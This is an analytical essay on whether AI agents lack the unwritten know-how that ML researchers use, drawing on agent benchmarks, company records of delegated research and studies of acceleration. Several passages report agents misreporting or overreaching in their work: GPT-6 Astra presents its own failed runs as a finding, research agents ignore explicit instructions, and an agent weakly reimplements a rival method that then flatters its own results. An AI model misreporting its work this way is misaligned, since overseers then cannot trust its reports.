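Marin's team trained on test questions because nobody connected a cleaning script with an older copy of the data. If an agent had made that mistake, a reviewer couldn't have told from that failure alone whether to blame the task description for leaving out the old copy or the agent for not checking the files. An automatic test can also be at fault, because it may reject a correct solution that differs from the one its writer had in mind.

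To tell these apart, a researcher can compare amended and original descriptions, as in the first step of the test for omissions, while keeping the agent, tools, budget and test of success the same. The effect of the knowledge K is

Δ = p(with K) − p(without K)

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Luck can easily hide or imitate such an effect. With 20 independent runs on each side and a success rate near one half, chance alone could produce a gap of 30 percentage points. Extra text can also help for reasons unrelated to its content, for example because a reminder keeps the agent working, so a careful study gives some runs the reminders without the knowledge. The added text must not give away the solution. If Δ is near zero, the agent may already have had the knowledge, or may have been unable to use it.

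### Two unwritten conventions

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, made this comparison on software projects using KoCo-Bench, a benchmark drawn from 25 real projects in areas such as model optimisation and reinforcement learning (training by reward). For each task, the agent writes a missing piece of a project and succeeds only if its code passes every test. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 19.1% of the tasks when running on DeepSeek-V3.2.

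The researchers first ruled out the possibility that the agent failed because it could not find the existing functions it needed. When they gave it the source code of every existing function used in the correct solution, its success rate rose by only a fifth, to about 23%. They then had the agent explore the project and summarise what it had learned about those functions. Adding these summaries to the source code raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

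In one of the failures, the agent was still missing a detail it needed to set up a retrieval system, which finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. The system converts each passage, and later each question, into a list of numbers called an embedding, then looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Another part of the project's code put each question into a fixed template before converting it. The passages needed the same template for their embeddings to match the questions' properly, but the agent converted them without it.

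The agent missed a second convention. It passed its language model connection directly to the retrieval engine, as the engine requires, but did not register the connection with a shared router that other parts of the program use to look up a model. When no model is registered there, those parts silently use a default. The agent's code ran without an error message but failed every test.

Jiang and colleagues searched the agent's record of its work and found no sign that it had looked for either convention or suspected that anything was missing. Like the visitors to the laser laboratories, the agent would have gained little from being able to ask questions.

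The researchers say this kind of knowledge exists only in developers' minds, but their example does not quite support that. The template is in the code that handles questions, and the router is in the code that consults it. Someone who read the code on both sides of each connection could have worked out the rule. Nothing in the project explained how the two sides fit together, which makes this relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. Like the length of the capacitor's lead, the rule is easy to write down once somebody has noticed it.

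### The same agents with notes

To supply the missing knowledge, Jiang and colleagues had the agent practise on the project. Their software, also called PRAXIS, removes the body of an existing function, has the agent rewrite it, and reports where the new version behaves differently from the old. After up to three rounds of correction, the agent writes short notes on its mistakes. The software attaches the notes to the function and its neighbours, and shows them whenever the agent opens that code in a later task. The practice functions did not overlap with the test functions, whose solutions the researchers had hidden beforehand.

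| Agent and model | Tasks solved without notes | Tasks solved with notes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Each row compares the same agent and model with and without the notes, so the notes, or something that came with them, made the difference. The percentages imply 131 tasks. With notes, the number OpenHands solved rose from 25 to 42 on DeepSeek, but by only two on Qwen. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 gained most because it combines strong general skills with little exposure to this kind of code. They did not test that, and GPT-5.5's very low score without notes may have another cause.

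When the researchers skipped the practice and extracted the notes directly from the source code, OpenHands on DeepSeek solved 36 tasks instead of 42. Eleven of the 17 extra successes therefore remained, and a difference of six tasks in 131 could easily be chance. The researchers take the drop as confirmation that nobody can recover tacit knowledge by analysing code, but it seems more likely that reading code recovers a good part of it, provided that something writes it down and shows it to the agent at the right time.

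Adding text did not always help. SWE-Exp, which collects lessons from an agent's earlier work, lowered the success rate to 7.8%. Jiang and colleagues think its lessons were too general and that it had no way to discard bad ones.

Two engineers sorted a random sample of 75 notes. About a third concerned rules specific to the project, such as how it calculates a reward. Most of the others concerned how to call the project's functions correctly, the inputs and outputs those functions assume, and what the code should do after an error. In a separate check of 50 tasks, the researchers judged that the notes had contributed meaningfully in 36.

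This method can only find knowledge that a person or program can put into a note. Even in the best case, the agent still failed more than half of the tasks, and the study does not establish why. The agent may have lacked ability, the practice may have missed a convention, or the tests may have rejected good alternatives. On another benchmark, made up of bugs in scientific software, the notes raised the success rate much less, from 27.2% to 31.2%.

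### Agents and experts in the same competitions

An experienced researcher brings more to a job than knowledge of project conventions. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun et al., 2026) studies how people and agents develop a model over many attempts. Its human data come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Many competitors publish successive versions of their code, and the researchers reconstructed 4,465 of these histories from 134 competitions.

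The study also ran two agents on seven of these competitions, for 12 hours at a time, and compared them with 430 human histories. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps editing a single working copy, while MLEvolve grows a tree of alternative solutions. Both used the same small model, gpt-5.4-mini, so the comparison gives little evidence of what a stronger model would do.

To make the histories comparable, the researchers matched each version that a person had deliberately saved with a version that an agent had submitted for scoring. They recorded each version's score and time, and used language models to label which stages of the work its code covered. The models also labelled each change between versions by what it altered, its apparent purpose, its size and its effect on the score. People checked 100 of the purpose labels and agreed with 81.

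People changed direction on 25% of their edits, for example by switching to a different base model or validation method. MLEvolve did so on 58%, but on average its scores did not improve over the next three steps, while people's did. Codex changed direction far less often than people did, on 9% of edits according to the main text and 2.8% according to a pooled figure in the appendix. Its rate depends heavily on how the runs are averaged because some contained fewer than ten edits.

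The agents almost never went back to an approach they had dropped. The top human competitors did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of those returns ended up better than the version they had gone back to. Codex returned once in 658 opportunities, and MLEvolve never did in 344. Yan and colleagues attribute this to memory, because Codex has no searchable record of its earlier attempts. If they are right, a better tool could remove this technical limit, but advice about when to reconsider would not be enough. Time may also explain part of the difference, since the people had weeks to change their minds.

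In other respects the agents did as well as people or better. When Codex's score fell below its own best, it recovered 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the top competitors, although its recoveries less often led to a new best. Codex was also at least as likely as people to average its predictions over several splits of the data, a standard guard against being misled by one lucky split.

Codex put more of its effort than people did into ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. But 78% of its ensemble edits only changed how much weight each existing model received, whereas the top competitors mostly added new models. This was one of the clearest differences, and a checklist would not have shown it. In the human histories, adding or changing a model made the next version more likely to improve, while adjusting the weights made improvement less likely.

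### What a page of advice changed

Yan and colleagues turned these observations into about 1,000 tokens of advice and gave it to Codex, keeping the model, tools, time and grader the same. They advised the agent, among other things, to begin with small edits, to start combining models in the first quarter of the run, and to stop repeating one kind of adjustment. Every 30 minutes, the agent also received the main points as a list of questions.

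Scores improved in five of the seven competitions by more than the usual difference between repeated runs, and the other two showed no clear change. One score rose from 0.545 to 0.877, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Another rose from 0.023 to 0.781. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because Codex had probably failed at something quite basic in both competitions, and because most conditions had only one run.

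The study included a control in which Codex received the periodic reminders without the advice. In the reported scores, these runs beat the original in three competitions by more than the usual variation between runs, although Yan and colleagues write that the control runs ended at or below the original score everywhere. Runs with the full advice did better than the control in all five competitions that improved, so the content of the advice mattered, but part of the gain may have come from the interruptions.

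Most of the advice is textbook practice, and Codex had already been following some of it, so it may have worked mainly as a cue to use what the model had learned in training rather than as a source of new knowledge. Such advice can be useful in a task description even when the agent could have recited it.

One instruction in the advice told the agent to cycle through different kinds of work and check regularly whether it was stuck on one. This seems to have failed outright. The main kind of work in the code changed on 13% to 14% of steps for human competitors, about 7% for earlier Codex runs, and only 2.2% for Codex with the advice. The measure depends on what the code mostly contains, so it may miss a change in the agent's work when the program includes a large ensemble. Still, the agent resembles Ryle's weak chess player, who remembers the maxim but doesn't see when to apply it.

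### Two research questions handed over whole

Research often has no equivalent of the score Kaggle gives after every attempt, so someone has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main question from each of two papers that were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, but not yet published. An agent tried to answer each question, and an author of the original paper reviewed the result as if it were a conference submission.

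For one question, the agent had to find out whether people can divide an AI model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. For the other, it had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that predicts missing values in tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data differed from the examples the model had seen and the difference made its predictions worse.

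Each agent had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 for calls to the language model, separate credit for graphics processors, and web access. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general agent program. The original authors wrote the task descriptions and avoided hinting at promising approaches. People stepped in to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline, and ask for clearer writing.

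The agents handled the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the study's collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not fix, and that did not happen. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject).

The reviewers could have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and also disclose that some of their core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the agents' own reviewing tools gave similar assessments and never recommended acceptance over 15 rounds of revision.

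Both agents gave up their most promising ideas early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours based on small experiments, then spent much of the remaining time arguing that no approach of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

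### Missing knowledge, poor judgement or lost context

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. They did not rerun the agents with better descriptions, so sorting the failures by cause is partly guesswork. One clue is whether the agent already had the information that would have prevented the failure.

| Failure | What the agent had available | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging what a publishable paper needs | The conference's review form, and published papers on the web | Poor judgement, perhaps with some missing knowledge |
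| Answering criticism with caveats instead of new ideas | Reviews that identified most of the main faults | Poor judgement or limited creativity |
| Not starting again after an approach had failed | Repeated rejections, and the means to start a fresh helper agent | Poor judgement |
| Managing time and money badly | A running count of both | Poor judgement of how much it could do in the time |
| Ignoring explicit instructions | The instructions | Lost context |

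The last row refers to rules about exploration time, outside reviews and page limits. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early but later ignored them, and both final papers ran over the page limit. An agent on a long job has to compress its record of earlier work to make room for more, and it can lose instructions in the process. The fault in OpenClaw made this worse by forcing 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run. The agent lost some of its context with each restart.

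In most rows, a longer task description would have repeated what the agent already had. For instance, the reviewing tools had flagged that its persona traits were hand-picked, but they listed this among many smaller problems, and the agent did not treat it as more serious than the rest. A researcher could write "deal with the choice of traits first", but only after reading the draft and seeing what was wrong with it.

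The clearest signs of missing knowledge are in the experts' reviews. The TabPFN task description encouraged the agent to use the model's internal workings and warned that a detector that ignored them would waste information. The agent tried several internal signals, but none helped. Nguyen remarked in a review that, in Nguyen's own experience, these signals don't work. The agent had spent much of its effort discovering something a task author could have told it in a sentence. The omission was deliberate, because the study was meant to test independent research, but a researcher who wanted the job done would have had good reason to mention it. Failed attempts often go unpublished, so an agent can't count on finding them in the literature.

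David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, commented informally that it missed the point of the original work, which was to create a space of traits that people could search and use in training future personas. The task description asked for a method, evidence that the traits were independent and a test on some other behaviour. It explained why personas matter for safety but did not mention this purpose, so an agent could have met all three requests and still disappointed the reviewer.

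A small experiment could test whether these two omissions mattered. Several copies of the same agent would receive the original task description, and several others would receive it with one added sentence about the signals that had already failed. Missing knowledge was a large part of the problem if the informed copies spent the time they saved on better ideas, but not if they abandoned the next approach just as quickly.

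Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with a different model and agent program, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Many of the failures recurred, although the new agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It also found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Failures that recur across two systems are less likely to be quirks of one program, but both agents worked from nearly the same instructions, so the repeat cannot show whether a poor task description or poor judgement caused them.

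### How much of a house standard reaches the agent?

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

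Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November results met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Many benchmarks use tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading, so high scores may not carry over to work of this kind.

The 65% average from October does not measure how close the best models are to taking over the work. Some requirements are much easier than others, and a report that meets two-thirds of them still goes back for revision. Epoch had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and dropping tasks that models can already do keeps the average down.

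Epoch had written down its standards in a rubric for the graders, but Hong and colleagues do not specify in their summary whether the models also saw it. For the design task, the models received many examples of Epoch's graphics. Fable 5.1 still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement, and better on clearly defined work such as coding.

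If the models worked only from examples, they had to infer criteria that the graders had in a list, and they lost some points because the task description was incomplete. Epoch could test this by including the rubric in half of the runs. Higher scores in those runs would suggest that the examples had not conveyed the standard. If the charts stayed crowded despite a written rule against crowding, the models probably lacked the skill to follow it.

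Another error in the October round is harder to attribute to the task description. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Marin's team, by contrast, had looked for a fault in their own work when GSM8K gave an implausible score. A warning to check the set-up before interpreting a surprising result is easy to write, and very probably appeared many times in GPT-6 Astra's training text.

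### Rebuilding a result from the paper

The physicists who failed to build a laser were working from an article, without access to a working device. The nearest equivalent in ML is to give an agent a paper without its code and have it reproduce the results. Many existing tests provide more than the paper or set a different task. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it in their survey, CORE-Bench supplies the original code and data, and the agent must run the code to reproduce the published numbers. RExBench requires the agent to extend published work and supplies the codebase, the hypotheses and instructions from experts. ResearchGym withholds the methods of five recent papers and requires the agent to invent its own, but provides the data, earlier methods for comparison and code for testing.

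Kirgis and colleagues, citing work on CORE-Bench, say that agents have become far better at reproducing published research over two years. Agents in that test start with the original researchers' code, so their success does not show how much the published article left out.

A closer test would compare three groups of runs: one with the paper alone, one with the paper and the authors' answers to the agent's questions, and one with the paper and the code. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much the agent could learn by asking. If the third group still did better than the second, that would suggest the code contained details that the agent did not know to ask about, or that the authors did not realise were important, as with the inductance of the laser's transformer.

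The TabPFN run includes an unplanned example of an agent rebuilding a method from its description. To show that its alarm was better than D3M, an existing method, the agent wrote its own version of D3M, although the original code was public. Nguyen asked why, and wanted the two versions compared. The agent's final self-review had raised the same weakness. If an agent builds a rival method badly, the rival scores poorly and the agent's own method looks better, so the agent has no reason to suspect a mistake.

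## What do AI companies' records of delegated research show?

The controlled tests of agents cover at most a few hundred tasks, which the testers chose. AI companies have much larger records of work that their own researchers needed done and delegated to agents. OpenAI published figures from such records in September and November 2026. The figures cover real jobs, in which researchers may have left knowledge out of their instructions. But nobody gave agents the same job with and without a particular piece of knowledge, so readers have to infer the effect of omissions from counts of successes and interventions.

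### How OpenAI measured success

For the September figures, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines and sorts records of other agents' work. The company grouped tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person, and excluded any task whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on harder tasks. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

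OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives the rates at which agents completed tasks without any intervention. According to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

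The unaided success rate excludes every job that an agent finished after a single remark from a researcher, and there may be many of these. If fewer than half of the successes on the longer tasks were unaided, the 13% unaided success rate in March implies an overall success rate above 26%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI had updated its method by November, and some of the agents that received help might have succeeded without it.

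### Which tasks the figures leave out

Excluding uncertain cases can change a success rate substantially. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly fail at 40, and the classifier cannot classify the other 20. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. The excluded tasks are also probably not typical. A job that ends in a working program is easy to classify, but "find out whether this idea is worth pursuing" may not have an outcome that anyone can look up. Researchers probably rely more on unwritten standards for that sort of job, so the rates are an especially poor guide to work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

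The classifier may also accept an agent's mistaken account of its own work. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra reported runs that had returned no answer as a finding about other models. A classifier that read the write-up without checking the token limit could easily have counted that task as a success.

Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change as they learn what agents do well. This selection effect could produce the whole rise that OpenAI reported. Suppose that agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of unclear ones all year. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegate in March are routine, the overall rate is

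0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

If three-fifths are routine by October, it is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%

although the agents have not improved at all.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned. Such a change could make the company's figures either overstate or understate how much the agents improved. In September the company reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found the same tendency among users of OpenAI's Codex. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If tasks also became harder within each time band, the company's figures understate the agents' improvement.

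Some tasks never reach an agent because they would take too long to explain. Suppose a job would take the researcher w hours, explaining it takes e hours and checking the result takes c hours. If the agent fails, the researcher does the job after all. With a probability of success p, delegation saves time when

e + c < p · w

For a three-hour job, a success rate of 23% leaves about 41 minutes for explaining and checking, and a rate of 46% leaves about 83. So as agents improve, researchers have reason to delegate jobs that need longer explanations. Jobs that need more explaining and checking than the limit allows do not appear in the success rates, even if they are hard to delegate because they depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

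Researchers may also have learned to write better task descriptions. Someone whose agent once trained on an outdated file will probably tell the agent about the file next time, and the success will look like an improvement in the agent. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks with the original instructions.

### Watching a run and deciding what to do

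Engineers often describe reading a loss curve as a matter of intuition, so a success rate of 79% for monitoring runs is surprising. It is easy to misread, though. The headline of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) might suggest that agents catch four faults in five, but the figure is the share of monitoring tasks that succeeded, and in many of those tasks there may have been no fault to find. If h is the share of healthy runs, a the chance that the agent correctly leaves a healthy run alone, and b the chance that it finds a real fault, then

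success rate = h · a + (1 − h) · b

If h were 75% and a were 95%, an agent would score 79% overall but find only 31% of the faults. These inputs are invented, and the real detection rate may be much higher, but the published figure is not enough to determine it.

Much of the work may not require judgement about curves either. An agent can do useful monitoring without the intuition that engineers describe if it reads the logs every few minutes and reports a stalled machine, as a simple timer did on the Trinity run.

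Even if an agent monitoring Marin's run had correctly reported every loss spike, the team would still have had to judge whether the run could recover and which repair to try.

OpenAI's records contain little about such decisions. For the September report, the company used a scheme by Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Technical help and monitoring grew noticeably between January and August, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. But OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, and decisions take few tokens to state. "Go back to step 196,000" takes about a dozen and may matter more than a long program. Planning's share may also be small because researchers prefer to keep that work for themselves. OpenAI states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, which requires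 authority as well as knowledge.

A laboratory could test whether a monitoring agent can also decide how to respond to alarms. The agent would record its recommendation at each alarm before anyone replied, and the laboratory would later compare the agent's advice and the engineer's with what happened. The comparison would be incomplete because the laboratory would see only the result of the action taken.

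The 25% rate for code that runs finished models is just as surprising. Such code has fairly explicit tests, since the model's output must be correct and arrive quickly. If agents mainly lacked intuition, they should do better at this than at monitoring. The rate may be low because the code has to fit in-house software with unwritten conventions, like those the notes in PRAXIS supplied. Alternatively, the engineering may be harder, or these tasks may have been longer.

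### Why fewer researchers came for help

Researchers at OpenAI used to take experiments that were not working to office hours held by other teams. Multiple teams noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one stopped holding sessions so it could improve its systems instead. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, their questions did not move to another channel run by people. Colleagues told the company that agents excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure.

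Office hours resemble the visits that laser builders made to each other. If researchers can now repair their experiments without that help, agents must have, or be able to find, some of the knowledge that experts used to pass on. The company's code, logs and error messages probably contain a good deal of it. Agents are particularly well suited to fixing infrastructure faults because they can check whether a job starts and keep trying repairs until it does. Fixing these faults is weak evidence that agents know which experiments are worth running.

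Attendance figures do not show which questions people stopped asking. Agents may now answer the common ones, leaving a few difficult ones that still need an expert. Experts who no longer see newcomers struggle may also have fewer chances to notice what they have never written down.

People are also writing down some know-how for agents as shareable "skills", such as Zhang's set for social science. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6% of Codex users use skills. That figure covers users in general, and people can use skills that others wrote.

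According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in the November report's survey of 101 researchers would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests researchers do not expect to miss their colleagues' unwritten knowledge much in that time. But the choice was hypothetical, and three months may be too short for the loss to become obvious.

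### What a person adds by stepping in

OpenAI's September report counts interventions but does not describe what people said in them. Suppose an agent is comparing two mixtures of training text, and the researcher sends it four messages in one afternoon:

- "The evaluation set changed in June, so ignore the older scores."
- "That difference is too small to mean anything. Repeat both runs."
- "We have dropped the larger model, so stop after the small ones."
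- "Yes, you can use the extra chips."

The message about the evaluation set supplies a missing fact that the researcher could have put in the task description. The message about the small difference seems to correct poor judgement, although the laboratory may have a rule about such differences that nobody had told the agent about. If the team decided to drop the larger model that afternoon, no task description could have included that news. The message about the chips only gives permission and adds no knowledge.

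The laboratory could separate most such cases by checking whether the content of the message was already true when the task began, and whether the agent could have found it in the files. If it was true from the start but absent from the files, it was an omission. If it was in the files, the agent overlooked it or failed to see that it mattered. If it became true only later, the aims or circumstances had changed. Judgement is harder to sort this way, because researchers may not know what standard they applied until they see a result that violates it.

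In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same scientific task, they did so more often when the request required greater expertise. They may have been adding expert knowledge that the model lacked, but the model may also have made more plain mistakes on difficult requests. The findings may not apply to agents that work alone for hours.

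The people OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", a common term for careless machine-made work. Their complaints suggest that many interventions correct the agents' judgement. But a researcher who forgets having left something out of the instructions may blame the agent's judgement for the result. The expert who reviewed the agent's persona paper thought it missed the point of the original work, but the task description had never stated that point. The interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

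A lack of interventions is weak evidence that the agent had everything it needed, because people can only correct problems they notice. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts of single tasks from researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. More than half described running the generated code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. Their confidence in their checking was not associated with how they had checked. The survey dates from 2025, and researchers at an AI laboratory may check more thoroughly. But more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, which leaves less attention for each. Fewer interventions could therefore result from busier researchers as well as from better agents.

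### One repair, three ways of counting

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To lead means to complete most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

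The pipeline repair fits Anthropic's description of work that Claude leads. OpenAI would count it as an unaided success only if the engineer's approval did not count as an intervention. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The repair might fall into that category if approval counts as steering. The three figures therefore cannot be used to rank the companies. They also don't separate cases where the engineer knew something Claude did not from cases where the engineer only had the authority to approve the work.

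According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. One clear advantage of this method is that it started from the work people did, whether or not they had delegated it, so tasks that researchers kept for themselves should still count. By this measure, more than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. But the method can only find work that left a written trace. It would miss a researcher's decision to do nothing after glancing at a curve, and such decisions are among the most likely to involve tacit knowledge. Claude also researched how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Claude's assessment of what matters in a task affects the result.

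Google DeepMind's public statements also differ in tone. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if agents speed up many tasks but the remaining ones limit the overall pace, or if Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely.

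### An outside estimate of the overall effect

METR, an independent evaluator, tried to measure whether research as a whole had sped up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The main result, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR* (2026), is that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

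METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the finding as Anthropic developing AI around twice as fast as a year ago. METR's estimate is narrower, because it concerns how well the models perform well-specified tasks, whose descriptions already contain most of what a model needs. A faster pace also does not show that agents have acquired researchers' know-how. People and agents produced these gains together, and the people may have supplied the missing knowledge through task descriptions and interventions. If METR is right, though, having to supply that knowledge has not prevented a substantial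 speed-up.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which makes the redacted material concealed knowledge in Collins's sense. METR's staff saw the evidence and write that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

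## Can agents get the knowledge without being told it?

When a researcher explains a task or corrects an agent, the agent gets only what the researcher can put into words. Machines cannot get the rest, according to an older argument about automation that the economist David Autor set out in 2014 as "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers can automate a task only if somebody can state its rules, and people cannot state the rules for cracking an egg or recognising a bird from a glimpse, so such tasks are hard to automate. Autor used the argument to explain why computers had taken over so much routine clerical work but so little cleaning or management.

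The usual reply is that a machine can learn from examples instead of rules. Nobody wrote down how to tell one bird from another, but programs trained on labelled photographs now do it well. Autor considered this reply in the same paper and was unsure how much machines could learn this way. Language models have since learned to hold conversations without being given the rules. But a machine that learns from examples needs plenty of them, and some sign of which ones are good. Unlike labelled photographs of birds, records of how experts rescued failing training runs are not plentiful.

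The builders of expert systems ran into the paradox in the 1980s. An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Engineers first had to elicit that knowledge from the specialist, and interviewing was the bottleneck. As Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, this kind of elicitation depends on experts' ability to verbalise their reasoning, and people then have to analyse and organise the answers. A language model can take over much of that work. Cho and colleagues tested whether it can also get round experts' difficulty in putting their reasoning into words by working from what they did.

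### Inferring rules from recorded decisions

The experts were maths tutors. An earlier project by Wang and other researchers had collected 700 short exchanges between tutors and children in the first five years of school, each ending in a child's mistake. In one, a child was asked how many cookies Mike had left after eating three of his four, and answered ten. The original tutor, a novice, called the answer a good try and awarded a point. An expert, asked to respond to the same mistake, suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

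Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, a method for reconstructing the decisions behind skilled work. The resulting framework set out the experts' own account of what they knew in three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step came with a list of options.

Cho and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write three accounts of how expert tutors think. For the first, the model saw no exchanges and relied on its training. For the second, it read 320 exchanges, each with the novice's reply and the expert's. For the third, it read the same 320 but had to produce exactly three steps, like the interview framework. The other two of the five conditions were the interview framework itself and no guidance.

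The researchers tested the guidance on GPT-4o and on people. GPT-4o used it to answer 122 exchanges it had not seen before. Separately, 456 people recruited online, who had no experience of tutoring maths, each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated all the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were, and also rated its own replies for how human they sounded.

| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's replies over no guidance | Novices tested | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
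|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without exchanges | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written from exchanges, three steps required | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| Written from exchanges, free form | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The free-form guidance from exchanges did better than the interview framework by 0.25 points when the model used it and by 0.52 when novices did, both statistically significant differences. Novices who read it scored about level with the experts, although the margin of error was around 0.7 points either way. The examples mattered, because guidance the model wrote without them did no better than the framework. The quality of GPT-4o's replies was unstable when it had inferred the guidance from only one to three exchanges, and levelled off at a higher score once it had enough exchanges. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker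 model, wrote guidance that did not improve its replies.

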